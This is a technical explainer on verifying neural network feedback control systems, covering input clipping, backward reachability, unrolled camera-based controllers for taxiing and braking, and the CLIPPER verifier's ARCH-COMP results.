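The example favours clipping because the bound depends only on x₁, so each cut is parallel to a side of the square. A diagonal cut can leave the box unchanged. If the states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 remain, they include points with x₁ = 1 and points with x₂ = 1, so the smallest box around them is still the whole square.

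For each selected unstable neuron, complete clipping recomputes the input range over only the states in the box that satisfy the diagonal condition. If a neuron's input is x₁ + x₂, its range shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−2, 0], and the neuron becomes stable.

This calculation is a linear program, but there is a faster method when there is only one condition. As in beta-CROWN, the algorithm adds β(g·x + h) to the function being minimized, where g·x + h ≤ 0 is the condition and β ≥ 0. Over a box, the resulting lower bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β. Its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input passes through zero, so the algorithm can find the maximum by sorting these points. With several conditions, it adjusts one β at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming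 solver limited to 10 iterations.

The table shows the number of boxes and the total time for the instances that each version proved on benchmarks from the verification competition. lsnc concerns the stability of neural control systems, ACAS Xu consists of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and nn4sys contains networks for computer systems. "Relaxed" here includes a change in the order of operations, so that the verifier cuts a box first and then clips each half separately.

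| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of boxes by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining box took more work. On nn4sys, complete clipping made the verifier slower. Relaxed clipping removed fewer boxes but saved time on all three benchmarks.

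The benefit of clipping is clearer on the harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove the stability of a two-dimensional quadrotor over a large set of states, with a time limit of three days. Without clipping, the verifier ran out of time. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For an even larger set, only complete clipping succeeded, and it took 29 hours.

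The 22-hour proof used 1.1 billion boxes. The quadrotor has six state variables, so a uniform grid with that many boxes would have only about 32 intervals per axis. Clipping and adaptive cuts make some six-dimensional problems feasible, but the number of boxes can still be very large.

### Working backward from an obstacle

Forward analysis starts from the initial states, and a large initial set has to be split into many pieces. Backward analysis starts from a target set, such as an obstacle, and computes an outer bound on the backprojection set, which contains every state from which the controller steers the plant into the target in a given number of steps. If this bound contains none of the initial states, the plant cannot reach the target in that number of steps.

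A network cannot be run in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 could come from any negative input. The verifier therefore has to relax the network in the forward direction, which requires a region of possible previous states. Earlier methods used the backreachable set, which contains all states from which at least one allowed control leads to the target. This set does not depend on the controller, so it can be much larger than the backprojection set, and the relaxations over it are loose.

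One remedy is to split the region. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses guided partitioning, which splits a cell further only if its volume is above a minimum and it may still contain states that lead to the target.

DRIP, by Everett and colleagues, shrinks the region instead. It relaxes the closed-loop map over the current region, uses the resulting linear bounds to discard states that cannot reach the target, and relaxes the map again over the remaining states. Clipping also uses a linear bound to remove part of a set.

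The hand-worked loop takes two rounds. Let the obstacle be the interval [0.3, 1], and consider previous states in [−1, 1]. The first pass with slope 0 gives

next state ≤ 3x/2 + 1/2.

A state that leads into the obstacle must have a next state of at least 0.3, so 3x/2 + 1/2 ≥ 0.3 and x ≥ −0.13. The second pass uses the region [−0.13, 1]. This range extends further above zero than below it, so DeepPoly's rule now selects slope 1 for the controller's neuron. The plant's neuron then turns out to be inactive, and the new bound is

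next state ≤ x/2.

This gives x ≥ 0.6, which is exact. A further round would change nothing.

With several state variables, the target and the regions can be polytopes. Each face of the target then gives a linear condition on the previous state, and this condition defines a new face of the region.

CROWN normally needs a box as its input set, and enclosing the polytope in a box would add back many of the states that the conditions removed. DRIP therefore writes each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An extra linear layer at the start of the graph converts the weights into a state. Concretization over these weights is simple, because the minimum of a linear function is its smallest coefficient plus the constant.

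For a double integrator and a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons, the error over five steps was 371 times smaller than with the earlier method, without any splitting and at a similar run time of about 0.3 seconds. The error is the excess area of the last computed set relative to the area of the true set. Refinement with boxes alone stopped improving the result after about five rounds, so the polytopes account for much of the gain.

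Splitting and refinement can also be combined. For a ground robot that has to avoid an obstacle, Everett and colleagues split the target into four cells, a quarter of the number in earlier work, and ran 15 rounds of refinement on each. The resulting one-step backprojection set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so a robot outside the obstacle cannot enter it in the next step or at any later time.

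DRIP also scales poorly with the number of dimensions and steps. Every round adds faces to the region, and the region for one step becomes the target for the step before it. In the worst case, the number of faces grows like k^T for k rounds and T steps. The number of corners can grow much faster, with an exponent that increases with the number of state variables. A variant of DRIP avoids computing corners by relaxing the map over a box, which gives looser bounds. The number of faces was not a problem in the experiments, but the systems had only two state variables.

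DRIP computes its first region with a linear program that requires a linear plant model, but refining that region needs only linear bounds on the closed-loop map. If the plant model is a neural network, a verifier could start from a box around all permitted states and refine it the same way, though it would probably need more rounds or some initial splitting.

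## Unrolling several control steps: camera-guided taxiing and braking

A controller that steers by camera receives an image instead of the state. Even a tiny greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 numbers, too many to split into boxes, and no formula describes which images a camera might take from a given position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator. This is a neural network, trained on example images, that produces a picture from the state and a few extra inputs z. The extra inputs, called latent variables, account for whatever else changes the picture, such as which part of a dashed centreline is in view. With the generator G in front of the controller, the closed-loop map has only a few inputs again:

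g(x, z) = f(x, π(G(x, z))).

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) put the generator, controller and plant into one graph and unrolled it over several control steps. They tested this on an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a car braking for an obstacle. In both systems, formulas describe the plant, and only the generator and controller are trained. A dynamics network could replace the formulas in the same graph.

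### One-step error and multi-step error

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a grid. For each cell, they computed an interval for the control, used the plant's formulas to find a box around the next states, and marked every cell the box touched. They then repeated the procedure from the marked cells. Cai and colleagues use this method as their baseline and attribute its looseness to two errors.

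One-step error is the excess that builds up within a single control period. It has two causes: the baseline passes the plant only an interval for the control, which loses the cancellation between state and control, and it encloses the result in a box. Putting the plant in the same graph as the controller removes much of this error.

Multi-step error arises between control periods, when the method replaces the computed set with whole grid cells and starts the next period from those cells. This error would occur even if each one-step calculation were exact.

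This second kind of error can grow quickly even in a loop without a network. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45° about the origin, and the initial set is an upright square of width 0.1 centred there. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier replaces the set with such a box after every step, the width grows by a factor of √2 each time.

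| Rotations by 45° | Width with a new box at every step | Width with all steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. The unrolled calculation multiplies the eight rotation matrices before it concretizes anything, and their product is the identity matrix, so the result is exact. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the same figures for this example, which goes back to Ramon Moore's work on interval analysis. This problem is called the wrapping effect, and *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) notes that it can make the computed set grow exponentially even when the true set stays small.

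Splitting the initial square helps only a little. With 10 × 10 pieces, each piece still grows 16-fold, and their union ends up 0.25 wide. Shorter steps widen the square more because they require more boxes per turn. A full turn in 36 steps of 10° widens it about 199-fold.

When the loop contains neural networks, unrolling no longer gives exact bounds, because each copy of a network adds relaxation error. The bounds can still be much tighter than those from starting afresh at each step. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) proved in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* that bounding the whole unrolled network at once can reduce the error that compounds in step-by-step analysis.

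Unrolling m steps gives only the states after step m, and the aircraft might leave the runway and return before then. Cai and colleagues therefore also compute the sets of states after 1, 2, ..., m − 1 steps from each starting cell.

### Taxiing: 661 cells down to 240

The aircraft's state consists of its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. It rolls at 5 m/s, and its front and back wheels are 5 m apart. With a time step of Δt = 0.05 seconds and steering angle φ, the plant is

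next p = p + 5Δt sin θ

next θ = θ + Δt tan φ.

A network estimates the position p and heading error θ from the image, and the controller uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. It updates the angle once per second and holds it constant for the 20 plant updates in each control step.

Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They then trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate it because most verification tools could not handle the original. The smaller generator and the controller together have eight fully connected layers and four inputs: two state variables, and two latent variables that range over [−0.8, 0.8].

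Cai and colleagues first appended the plant's formulas to this network as an extra layer and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the result. This failed because the formulas include the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90°. If the verifier's first, loose range for the angle extends past 90°, the tangent has no finite bound for the verifier to refine. But with p in metres and the angles in degrees, the steering law gives at most about 21° anywhere on the grid if the estimates are accurate. Clipping the angle to the aircraft's mechanical steering limit before taking the tangent might avoid the problem, provided that the verifier uses the clipped range.

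Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, a tool that analyzes ReLU networks exactly. It divides the input set into parts on which the network is linear and stores each part of the output as a star set, which is a polytope of inputs together with a linear map. The map preserves the link between state and control. For the sine and tangent, they used a linear approximation plus an interval for its largest error. The taxiing results therefore support joining and unrolling the graph, but they are not evidence for CROWN bounds.

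The next table lists the number of reachable cells on a 128 × 128 grid. For the last column, the analysis starts from all positions within 10 m of the centreline and all headings within 10°, and runs until the reachable set stops changing.

| Method | One initial cell, after 2 control steps | Wide initial set, after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, control passed on as an interval | 55 | 661 |
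| Joint graph, one step at a time | 40 | 383 |
| Joint graph, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 |

The baseline's converged set is 175% larger than the one from two-step unrolling. Joining the graph accounts for about two thirds of the reduction, and unrolling for the rest.

All three sets converge near the middle of the runway, so the tighter ones don't change the conclusion here, but they do in harder versions of the problem. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only two-step unrolling could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the baseline failed and both versions of the joint graph succeeded.

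Analyzing all cells took 51 hours of machine time for one control step and 3,955 hours for two, or 77 times as long.

### Braking: no proofs until the second step

The car's state is its distance d from a stationary obstacle and its speed v. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, read the plant's constants from the released model:

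next d = d − vΔt

next v = v − (2.53 + 5.40u)Δt.

The braking command u lies between 0 and 1, and the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even when u is 0. The controller runs at 20 Hz, so Δt is 0.05 seconds. The generator and the plant both take the distance as input, and the controller and the plant both take the speed.

Cai and colleagues built two versions:

- In the convolutional version, the generator produces greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a second network estimates the distance from them. Together they have eight convolutional layers.
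- The transformer version uses colour images of the same size, with 24 times as many output values as the taxiing generator. It has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers.

Both versions have four latent variables in [−0.01, 0.01]. Another network, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 ReLUs, computes a braking command from the estimated distance and the true speed.

These networks are too large for nnenum and contain operations other than ReLU, but alpha-beta-CROWN could bound the joint graph because the plant is linear. For each cell, Cai and colleagues used simulations to find the smallest range of grid cells that might contain the next states. They then used the verifier to try to prove that no next state falls outside this range, and widened the range until the proof succeeded. Finally, they searched backward through the resulting transition table for all cells that might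 lead to a collision.

The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Cai and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations per cell, and a cell counts as falsified if any of them ends in a collision. It may still contain safe states. At 20 Hz, the convolutional version gave these results:

| Steps unrolled | Proved safe | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
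| 3 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |

The baseline is looser than the joint graph with one step, so it cannot prove any cell safe either.

The one-step method fails mainly because it rounds the car's state out to whole cells after every step, rather than because of the networks. Suppose the car is about 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. It moves at most 0.015 m in one step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, so the method moves its nearest possible position 0.6 m closer. The car also loses less than 0.3 m/s in the step unless the controller brakes at more than about 64% of full force. Its top speed therefore stays in the same row of cells, and the method rounds it back up to 0.3 m/s. After 99 steps, or five seconds, the nearly stationary car appears to have reached the obstacle. Over three steps, though, the car loses at least 0.38 m/s even without braking, which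 is more than the 0.3 m/s height of a cell.

Cai and colleagues therefore tried lower control frequencies, which leave more time between roundings. Sorting their results by this time shows how much it matters:

| Time between roundings (seconds) | Control frequency | Steps unrolled | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
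| 0.20 | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

An appendix table in the paper has the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz the wrong way round. The figures here follow the main text.

The number of proofs is almost the same whether the extra time comes from unrolling or from a slower controller. Slower control made the car slightly less safe, with falsified cells rising from 3,521 at 10 Hz to 3,617 at 5 Hz. But with three steps unrolled, the undecided share of the grid fell from 38.7% at 20 Hz to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz.

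The transformer version at 10 Hz had 390 proved cells with one step, 2,890 with two and 5,707 with three. With three steps, 3,517 cells were falsified and 776 were undecided. These counts are very close to those of the much smaller convolutional version, which again suggests that the grid was the bottleneck.

### How far a loop can be unrolled

Cai and colleagues unrolled no more than two steps for taxiing and three for braking. A braking manoeuvre can last 238 steps, so they could unroll only a small part of it.

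Each additional step adds another copy of the generator and the controller. Later copies also receive a wider range of states, so more of their neurons are likely to be unstable. This slows exact analysis down most, which fits the 77-fold increase for taxiing. Bound propagation scales better. Cai and colleagues report these total run times in hours for the braking system, and their text links the convolutional times to the 10 Hz controller:

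| Steps unrolled | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 2,631 |
| 2 | 169 | 3,113 |
| 3 | 374 | 3,609 |

These are sums over machines with different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

Like the disturbance w in a plant model, the latent variables need a separate copy for each step, because the image can change from one step to the next. The braking graph therefore has 6 inputs for one step, 14 for three and 954 for all 238. Halving the range of each of the 14 inputs once gives 16,384 boxes. Cai and colleagues split the state space into cells but did not split the latent ranges.

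Verifying even a single control step can require too much memory. Akinwande and colleagues found that the problem with the released 3.86-million-parameter colour-image generator did not fit on an H100 graphics card. Cai and colleagues had analyzed the transformer version at 10 Hz, so the limit also depends on how the verifier sets up the calculation.

Operations with unbounded outputs can also cause failures. The tangent already caused one in the first taxiing step, and unrolling makes them more likely because angles computed in later copies have wider ranges. Division causes the same problem when the divisor's computed range includes zero.

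### The 3,868 undecided cells

Two papers from 2026 returned to the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided at 20 Hz. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of them using CLIPPER, their branch-and-bound verifier for feedback loops. Nearly all of these needed no analysis of the networks. The car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² or more whatever the controller does, so it needs at most about v²/5.06 metres to stop from speed v, or about 45 m from 15 m/s. A cell is therefore safe if, in every state it contains, the car has more room than this formula gives for its speed.

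| Argument | Undecided cells settled |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance without braking | 1,105 |
| Network and plant bounded one step at a time | 44 |
| Unrolled graph bounded back to the initial cell | 9 |
| At least one of the three | 1,116 |

Some cells appear in more than one row, so the network bounds settled only 11 cells that the stopping distance had not. The other 2,752 remained undecided.

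In *Stochastic World Models*, Akinwande and colleagues then settled the whole grid, using the same greyscale generator. They proved 6,536 cells safe and falsified 3,464, one more than before. The proofs came from these analyses:

| Analysis | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| Forward bounds, one step at a time | 2,208 |
| The same with optimized relaxations and smaller boxes | 551 |
| Unrolled graph | 3 |
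| Backward analysis from the obstacle | 3,774 |

The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. The bounds do not account for floating-point rounding.

Like the earlier one-step method, the forward analysis computes a new box at every step, but it succeeded where that method had proved nothing. The main difference is that it passes each box directly to the next step instead of rounding it outward to the grid. It can also split a difficult cell into smaller ones, usually up to 36.

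Akinwande and colleagues say that they have not yet determined why unrolling helped so little. Part of the reason may be that the braking system has little multi-step error left to remove once the grid rounding is gone. If all cars brake equally, the nearest possible position always belongs to the car that started nearest and fastest, and the farthest to the one that started farthest and slowest. Both are corners of the initial box, so drawing a new box at each step does not widen the range of distances or speeds. In a rotating plant, such as the 45° example, it does.

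The count of 3,774 also raises doubts about what the original proofs established. It includes all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe, and the other 1,105 match the number settled by stopping distance. Applying the stopping-distance rule to the whole grid gives about 3,776 safe cells, the same number up to rounding of the constants. So from every cell that three-step unrolling proved safe at 20 Hz, the car would apparently stop in time without ever braking, and those proofs would hold for any controller. At 10 Hz and 5 Hz, three-step unrolling proved many more cells safe than this rule can explain, so some of those proofs do depend on the networks. The results for the 2,762 cells that Akinwande and colleagues settled by forward and unrolled analysis also depend on the networks.

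For the colour version at 20 Hz, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the large generator with one of about 29,000 parameters. Its single latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so a proof covers a stated range of lighting conditions. In 550 GPU-hours, they proved 4,677 cells safe and falsified 3,498. They had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825.

This result uses a convolutional network to estimate the distance instead of the released network with self-attention, which is harder to bound. A test with 10 GPU-hours per network proved 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with the attention network at its released size. The released-size network estimated distances more than twice as accurately as the other two, so the controller that is easiest to verify may not be the best one to drive with.

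### Generated images are not camera images

These proofs show that the loop is safe for every image the generator can produce, but they do not apply if a real camera takes a picture outside that set.

A poor generator can make a proof easier by leaving out difficult images. One of the small runway generators Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in view. To detect such gaps, they searched for the generator's closest match to each training image and measured the distance between the two in pixel values. They rejected this generator and used one with much smaller distances. They also narrowed the latent range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because images near the edges of the range often had artefacts. This hardly changed the distances, but it reduced the set of images that the proof covers.

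The generated images match less closely for the driving scenes. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with held-out frames using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. The greyscale generator used for the 10,000 settled cells scored 0.449, and their own colour generator scored 0.823. The held-out frames came from a driving simulator, so even a perfect score would not show that either generator matches a real camera.

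In principle, a verifier could allow for the mismatch between real and generated images by adding an error to every pixel, just as a disturbance w accounts for errors in a plant model. With 32 × 32 greyscale images, this would add 1,024 inputs per control step. It would also require a guaranteed limit on the mismatch.

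## Branch and bound over the whole horizon: the CLIPPER experiments

Cai and colleagues unrolled the braking loop for at most three steps, because every step added another image generator to the graph. A controller that reads the state directly is far smaller, so a verifier can unroll its loop over the whole horizon. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues do this for horizons of up to 50 steps with their verifier CLIPPER, which is built on auto_LiRPA.

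The graph chains T copies of the update

next x = x + δ(F(x) + Bu(x) + ε).

Here δ is the time step, F gives the rates of change without control, u is the controller, the matrix B determines which state variables the control drives, and ε is a disturbance. Each step has its own copy of the controller, its own plant nodes for F and its own ε. An affine node adds these terms to the current state to produce a state node, which is the input to the next step. One test system, a simple car model called the unicycle, has four state variables and a controller with 500 ReLUs. Over 50 steps, its graph has 25,000 ReLUs, 100 nonlinear plant nodes and 54 inputs (the four initial values and one speed disturbance per step).

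In all of these experiments, F is a formula, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, rather than a trained network. CLIPPER encloses it between two affine functions. If a dynamics network replaced F, the plant nodes would be ordinary neurons with ordinary relaxations. The update already has the form of a residual next-state model, and the unrolling, the order of the passes and the splitting of later states would work the same way. The enclosures would not carry over, because they need a grid over every variable that a plant term uses. With ten points per axis, the grid has 100 points for speed and heading but would have a million for a network with six inputs.

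### Affine bounds from a grid

The enclosures come from OvertPoly, an earlier verifier that Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures*. To enclose speed × cos(heading), OvertPoly first bounds the cosine alone. It splits the heading range at the cosine's inflection points and bounds each part with chains of secants and tangents, placing the breakpoints to minimize the area between chain and curve. It then extends the bounds on both factors to a common grid of speeds and headings and multiplies them, which gives a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) at every grid point p. Between grid points, the enclosure interpolates these values linearly over triangles.

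OvertPoly hands these many-sided surfaces to a mixed-integer solver, which needs binary variables to select a piece. CLIPPER replaces each surface with a single affine function, which bound propagation can use directly. For any slope vector a, the lower bound is

a·x + b, with b = the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points p.

This choice of b keeps the affine function at or below L at every grid point. Inside a triangle, the function and the interpolated surface are each the same weighted average of their corner values, so the function stays at or below the surface there too. The slopes are free, like α for a ReLU, and CLIPPER tunes them by gradient steps.

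Splitting an interval can tighten a linear lower bound, as the cosine on [−1, 1] shows. With grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the lower values are 0.54, 1 and 0.54. The best single line by area is the constant 0.54, which is 0.46 too low at zero. After a split at zero, the right half has only two grid points, and the line 1 − 0.46x passes through both, so it matches the grid enclosure on that half. The slope has to change to get this improvement, because with slope 0 the bound on each half would still be 0.54.

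### Boxed and symbolic propagation

CLIPPER can propagate bounds through time in two ways. Boxed propagation, which the paper calls concrete, computes a box around the next state and starts again from that box. This takes two bounds per state variable and step, or 400 for the unicycle, and each bound involves only one copy of the loop. It drops every dependence between coordinates and between steps, so it is subject to the wrapping effect. Symbolic propagation runs the backward pass from a later state through all the copies to the initial state and the disturbances, and computes numerical bounds only at the end.

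The symbolic pass still needs intermediate bounds from an earlier boxed pass. A separate backward pass for each neuron would give tighter intermediate bounds, but the unicycle's graph has 25,000 neurons, and half of those passes would have to go back more than 25 steps to reach the initial state. CLIPPER instead computes a box for each step once. These boxes give the ranges for the plant nodes, and interval arithmetic starting from the same boxes gives the ranges inside each controller copy.

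Some of the looseness of the boxed bounds therefore carries over to the symbolic ones. In the rotating-square example, the boxes are 16 times too wide after eight steps. A ReLU centred on zero at the ninth step would then have a relaxation gap 16 times larger than necessary, and a cosine would have a gap about 240 times larger than necessary.

CLIPPER uses boxes by default and computes a symbolic bound only for a step where the check fails. Earlier, *OVERT* (2021) mixed the two on a fixed schedule, for example by computing nine boxed sets, then a symbolic one at step 10, and repeating the pattern. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) compares such a schedule with refinement on demand, using auto_LiRPA for the bounds. The robot in that paper has three state variables and a controller with 70 hidden neurons, and its motion is given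 by formulas. It has to pass two obstacles in 52 steps.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only, initial set in 648 pieces | 540 | Proved |
| Symbolic at every step | 390 for 40 steps | Out of memory |
| Symbolic at every tenth step | 9.7 | Not proved |
| Symbolic only after a box touches an obstacle | 9.3 | Proved |

On-demand refinement used plain boxes for the first 35 steps because none of them touched an obstacle, even though they had become very loose by then. When a box touched the second obstacle, the algorithm went back and recomputed a chain of symbolic sets from the initial state, each spanning up to ten steps. The fixed schedule takes about as long but computes its tight sets at steps where they may not matter. It succeeded with a symbolic set every eight steps and failed at every longer interval that Rober and How tried, up to 24. On-demand refinement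 succeeded at every interval they tried from eight to 24.

### Splitting a state in the middle of the horizon

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, CLIPPER runs the same kind of branch and bound as alpha-beta-CROWN, but with more ways to split a subproblem. It can split the range of any state variable at any step, or the input range of any neuron in any copy of the controller. Splitting the state at step 0 is ordinary input splitting, but splitting it at a later step has no equivalent when verifying a single network.

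Suppose the verifier must halve the range of headings at step 15, and all four initial coordinates contribute equally to its width. If it splits the initial set, it has to halve all four coordinates, which makes 16 boxes. Splitting the headings directly at step 15 makes only two, but the analysis of each half then starts from a box at step 15 and no longer uses the link between that state and the initial one.

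Each half also needs its own boxed pass for the later steps. Suppose the verifier splits the state of the hand-worked loop at zero. At the next step, the controller's neuron is on for all states from the right half and off for all states from the left half. A relaxation that treats the neuron as on is exact for the first group and wrong for the second, because it would give ReLU(−1) = −1. CLIPPER therefore restarts the boxed pass from each half, runs a backward pass over the remaining steps, and accepts the property only if it is proved for every half.

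CLIPPER computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each node and splits the node with the largest gradient. This puts cuts of state variables and splits of neurons on one scale. The score as the paper describes it does not include the width of the node's interval, unlike the rule that multiplies a coefficient by that width. It could therefore favour a variable with a steep effect but little range left to cut, and it would depend on the choice of units.

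CLIPPER cuts the range at its midpoint, or at the nearest grid line if a plant enclosure depends on the variable being split. If another enclosure has no grid line at the cut, CLIPPER extends that enclosure's domain outward to its next grid line. The two halves then overlap, which is sound but repeats some work.

### Twelve instances from ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition among verification tools for control systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 benchmarks whose neural controllers each have at most a thousand neurons. Akinwande and colleagues used nine of these benchmarks, which yield 12 instances, and left out the double pendulum, the cart-pole and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They discretized the differential equations with Euler's method, as the organizers recommend.

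CLIPPER's main competitor is CORA, which represents the reachable states as polynomial zonotopes (sets that can have curved boundaries) and propagates them through both the controller and the plant. The other two tools in the table, immrax and CROWN-Reach, use CROWN for the controller and a different method for the plant. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool failed or its sets were too loose.

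| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| TORA 1 (cart on a spring) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
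| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| **Solved** | | | **10** | **8** | **7** | **4** |

An asterisk marks an instance whose property is false in discrete time. On these four instances, a tool gets credit for computing the reachable sets, because there is no true property to prove. Without them, CLIPPER has six proofs, CORA five, immrax three and CROWN-Reach one. CLIPPER's lead over CORA is one instance, attitude control.

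CLIPPER improves most on its mixed-integer predecessors, OvertPoly and the earlier OVERTVerify. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly took 66 minutes, and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours. Both predecessors supported only four of the 12 instances. Seven of the others have controllers with sigmoid or tanh units, which the predecessors' encodings cannot express, and the encoding for the airplane was too large.

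CORA was about six times as fast as CLIPPER on the unicycle, three times as fast on Navigation 1 and 14 times as fast on Navigation 2. In all three instances where CORA was faster, a vehicle turns as it drives, which rotates the set of possible positions. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER needs more splits in these instances because its boxes fit a rotated set badly. CORA also computed the smallest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER.

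The two navigation instances have the same task but different controllers. The second controller's training accounted for uncertainty in the state. CLIPPER verified it in an eighth of the time it took to verify the first, and CORA in 1/36 of the time.

### What discrete time does to the comparison

CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach competed as continuous-time tools. CORA and immrax also have a discrete mode, but CROWN-Reach does not, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to replace its integration of the differential equation with the Euler update and remove the error terms that cover the time between steps. They also checked every tool's settings against its competition scripts. CORA had been running with one default configuration. Using settings for each benchmark made its sets smaller, but it solved the same instances.

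All the tools in the table therefore analyze the same discrete map, but CORA and CROWN-Reach do much worse on it than in their usual setting. In the 2025 competition, each proved ten of these 12 instances and refuted an eleventh, the airplane, leaving only spacecraft docking open. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the same outcome for both tools in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The quadrotor, which no tool solved in discrete time, took CORA 33 seconds there, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces.

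These results also cast doubt on an explanation in *Closing the Loop*, which attributes CORA's failures on attitude control and the airplane to computation that grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. In continuous time, CORA proved the attitude control property, with the same six variables, in 3.4 seconds, so something about the discrete version must be harder for it.

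Euler's method with long steps can change how the modeled system behaves. The TORA cart swings on a spring without friction, so its real amplitude stays nearly constant. An Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies the amplitude by √1.25, or about 1.12, so ten steps roughly triple it. This growth is probably why the properties of TORA 2 and 3, which several tools proved in continuous time, are false in the discrete version.

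For TORA 1, the published parameters contradict the published result. The paper gives a time step of one second, and the property requires all four state variables to stay between −2 and 2. If the cart starts at position x₁ with velocity x₂, its position after three Euler steps is

2x₂ − 2x₁ + c,

where c comes from the rotating weight inside the cart and is at most 0.3 in size. The initial set has x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≤ −0.6, so the position is −2.1 or lower. Every trajectory leaves the safe range, whatever the controller does, and yet the paper lists proofs from five tools. The most likely explanation is that the code uses a shorter step for the plant than the paper prints. If it does not, those proofs are wrong.

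A dynamics network avoids the conversion problem because it is trained to predict discrete steps. The discrete comparison is therefore more relevant to a loop with a learned plant, although the tools may rank differently on networks than on formulas.

### Testing the parts separately

auto_LiRPA can already relax cosines, sines and products, so CLIPPER's grid enclosures are not strictly necessary for a plant like the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues compared the alternatives at step 15, with 50 gradient steps for the slopes and no splitting.

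| How the plant terms are relaxed | Volume of the set (millionths) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each term as a whole, from its grid | 4.07 | 12.4 |
| Operation by operation, grid-based bounds | 1.23 | 88.3 |
| Operation by operation, auto_LiRPA's own bounds | 1.21 | 88.0 |

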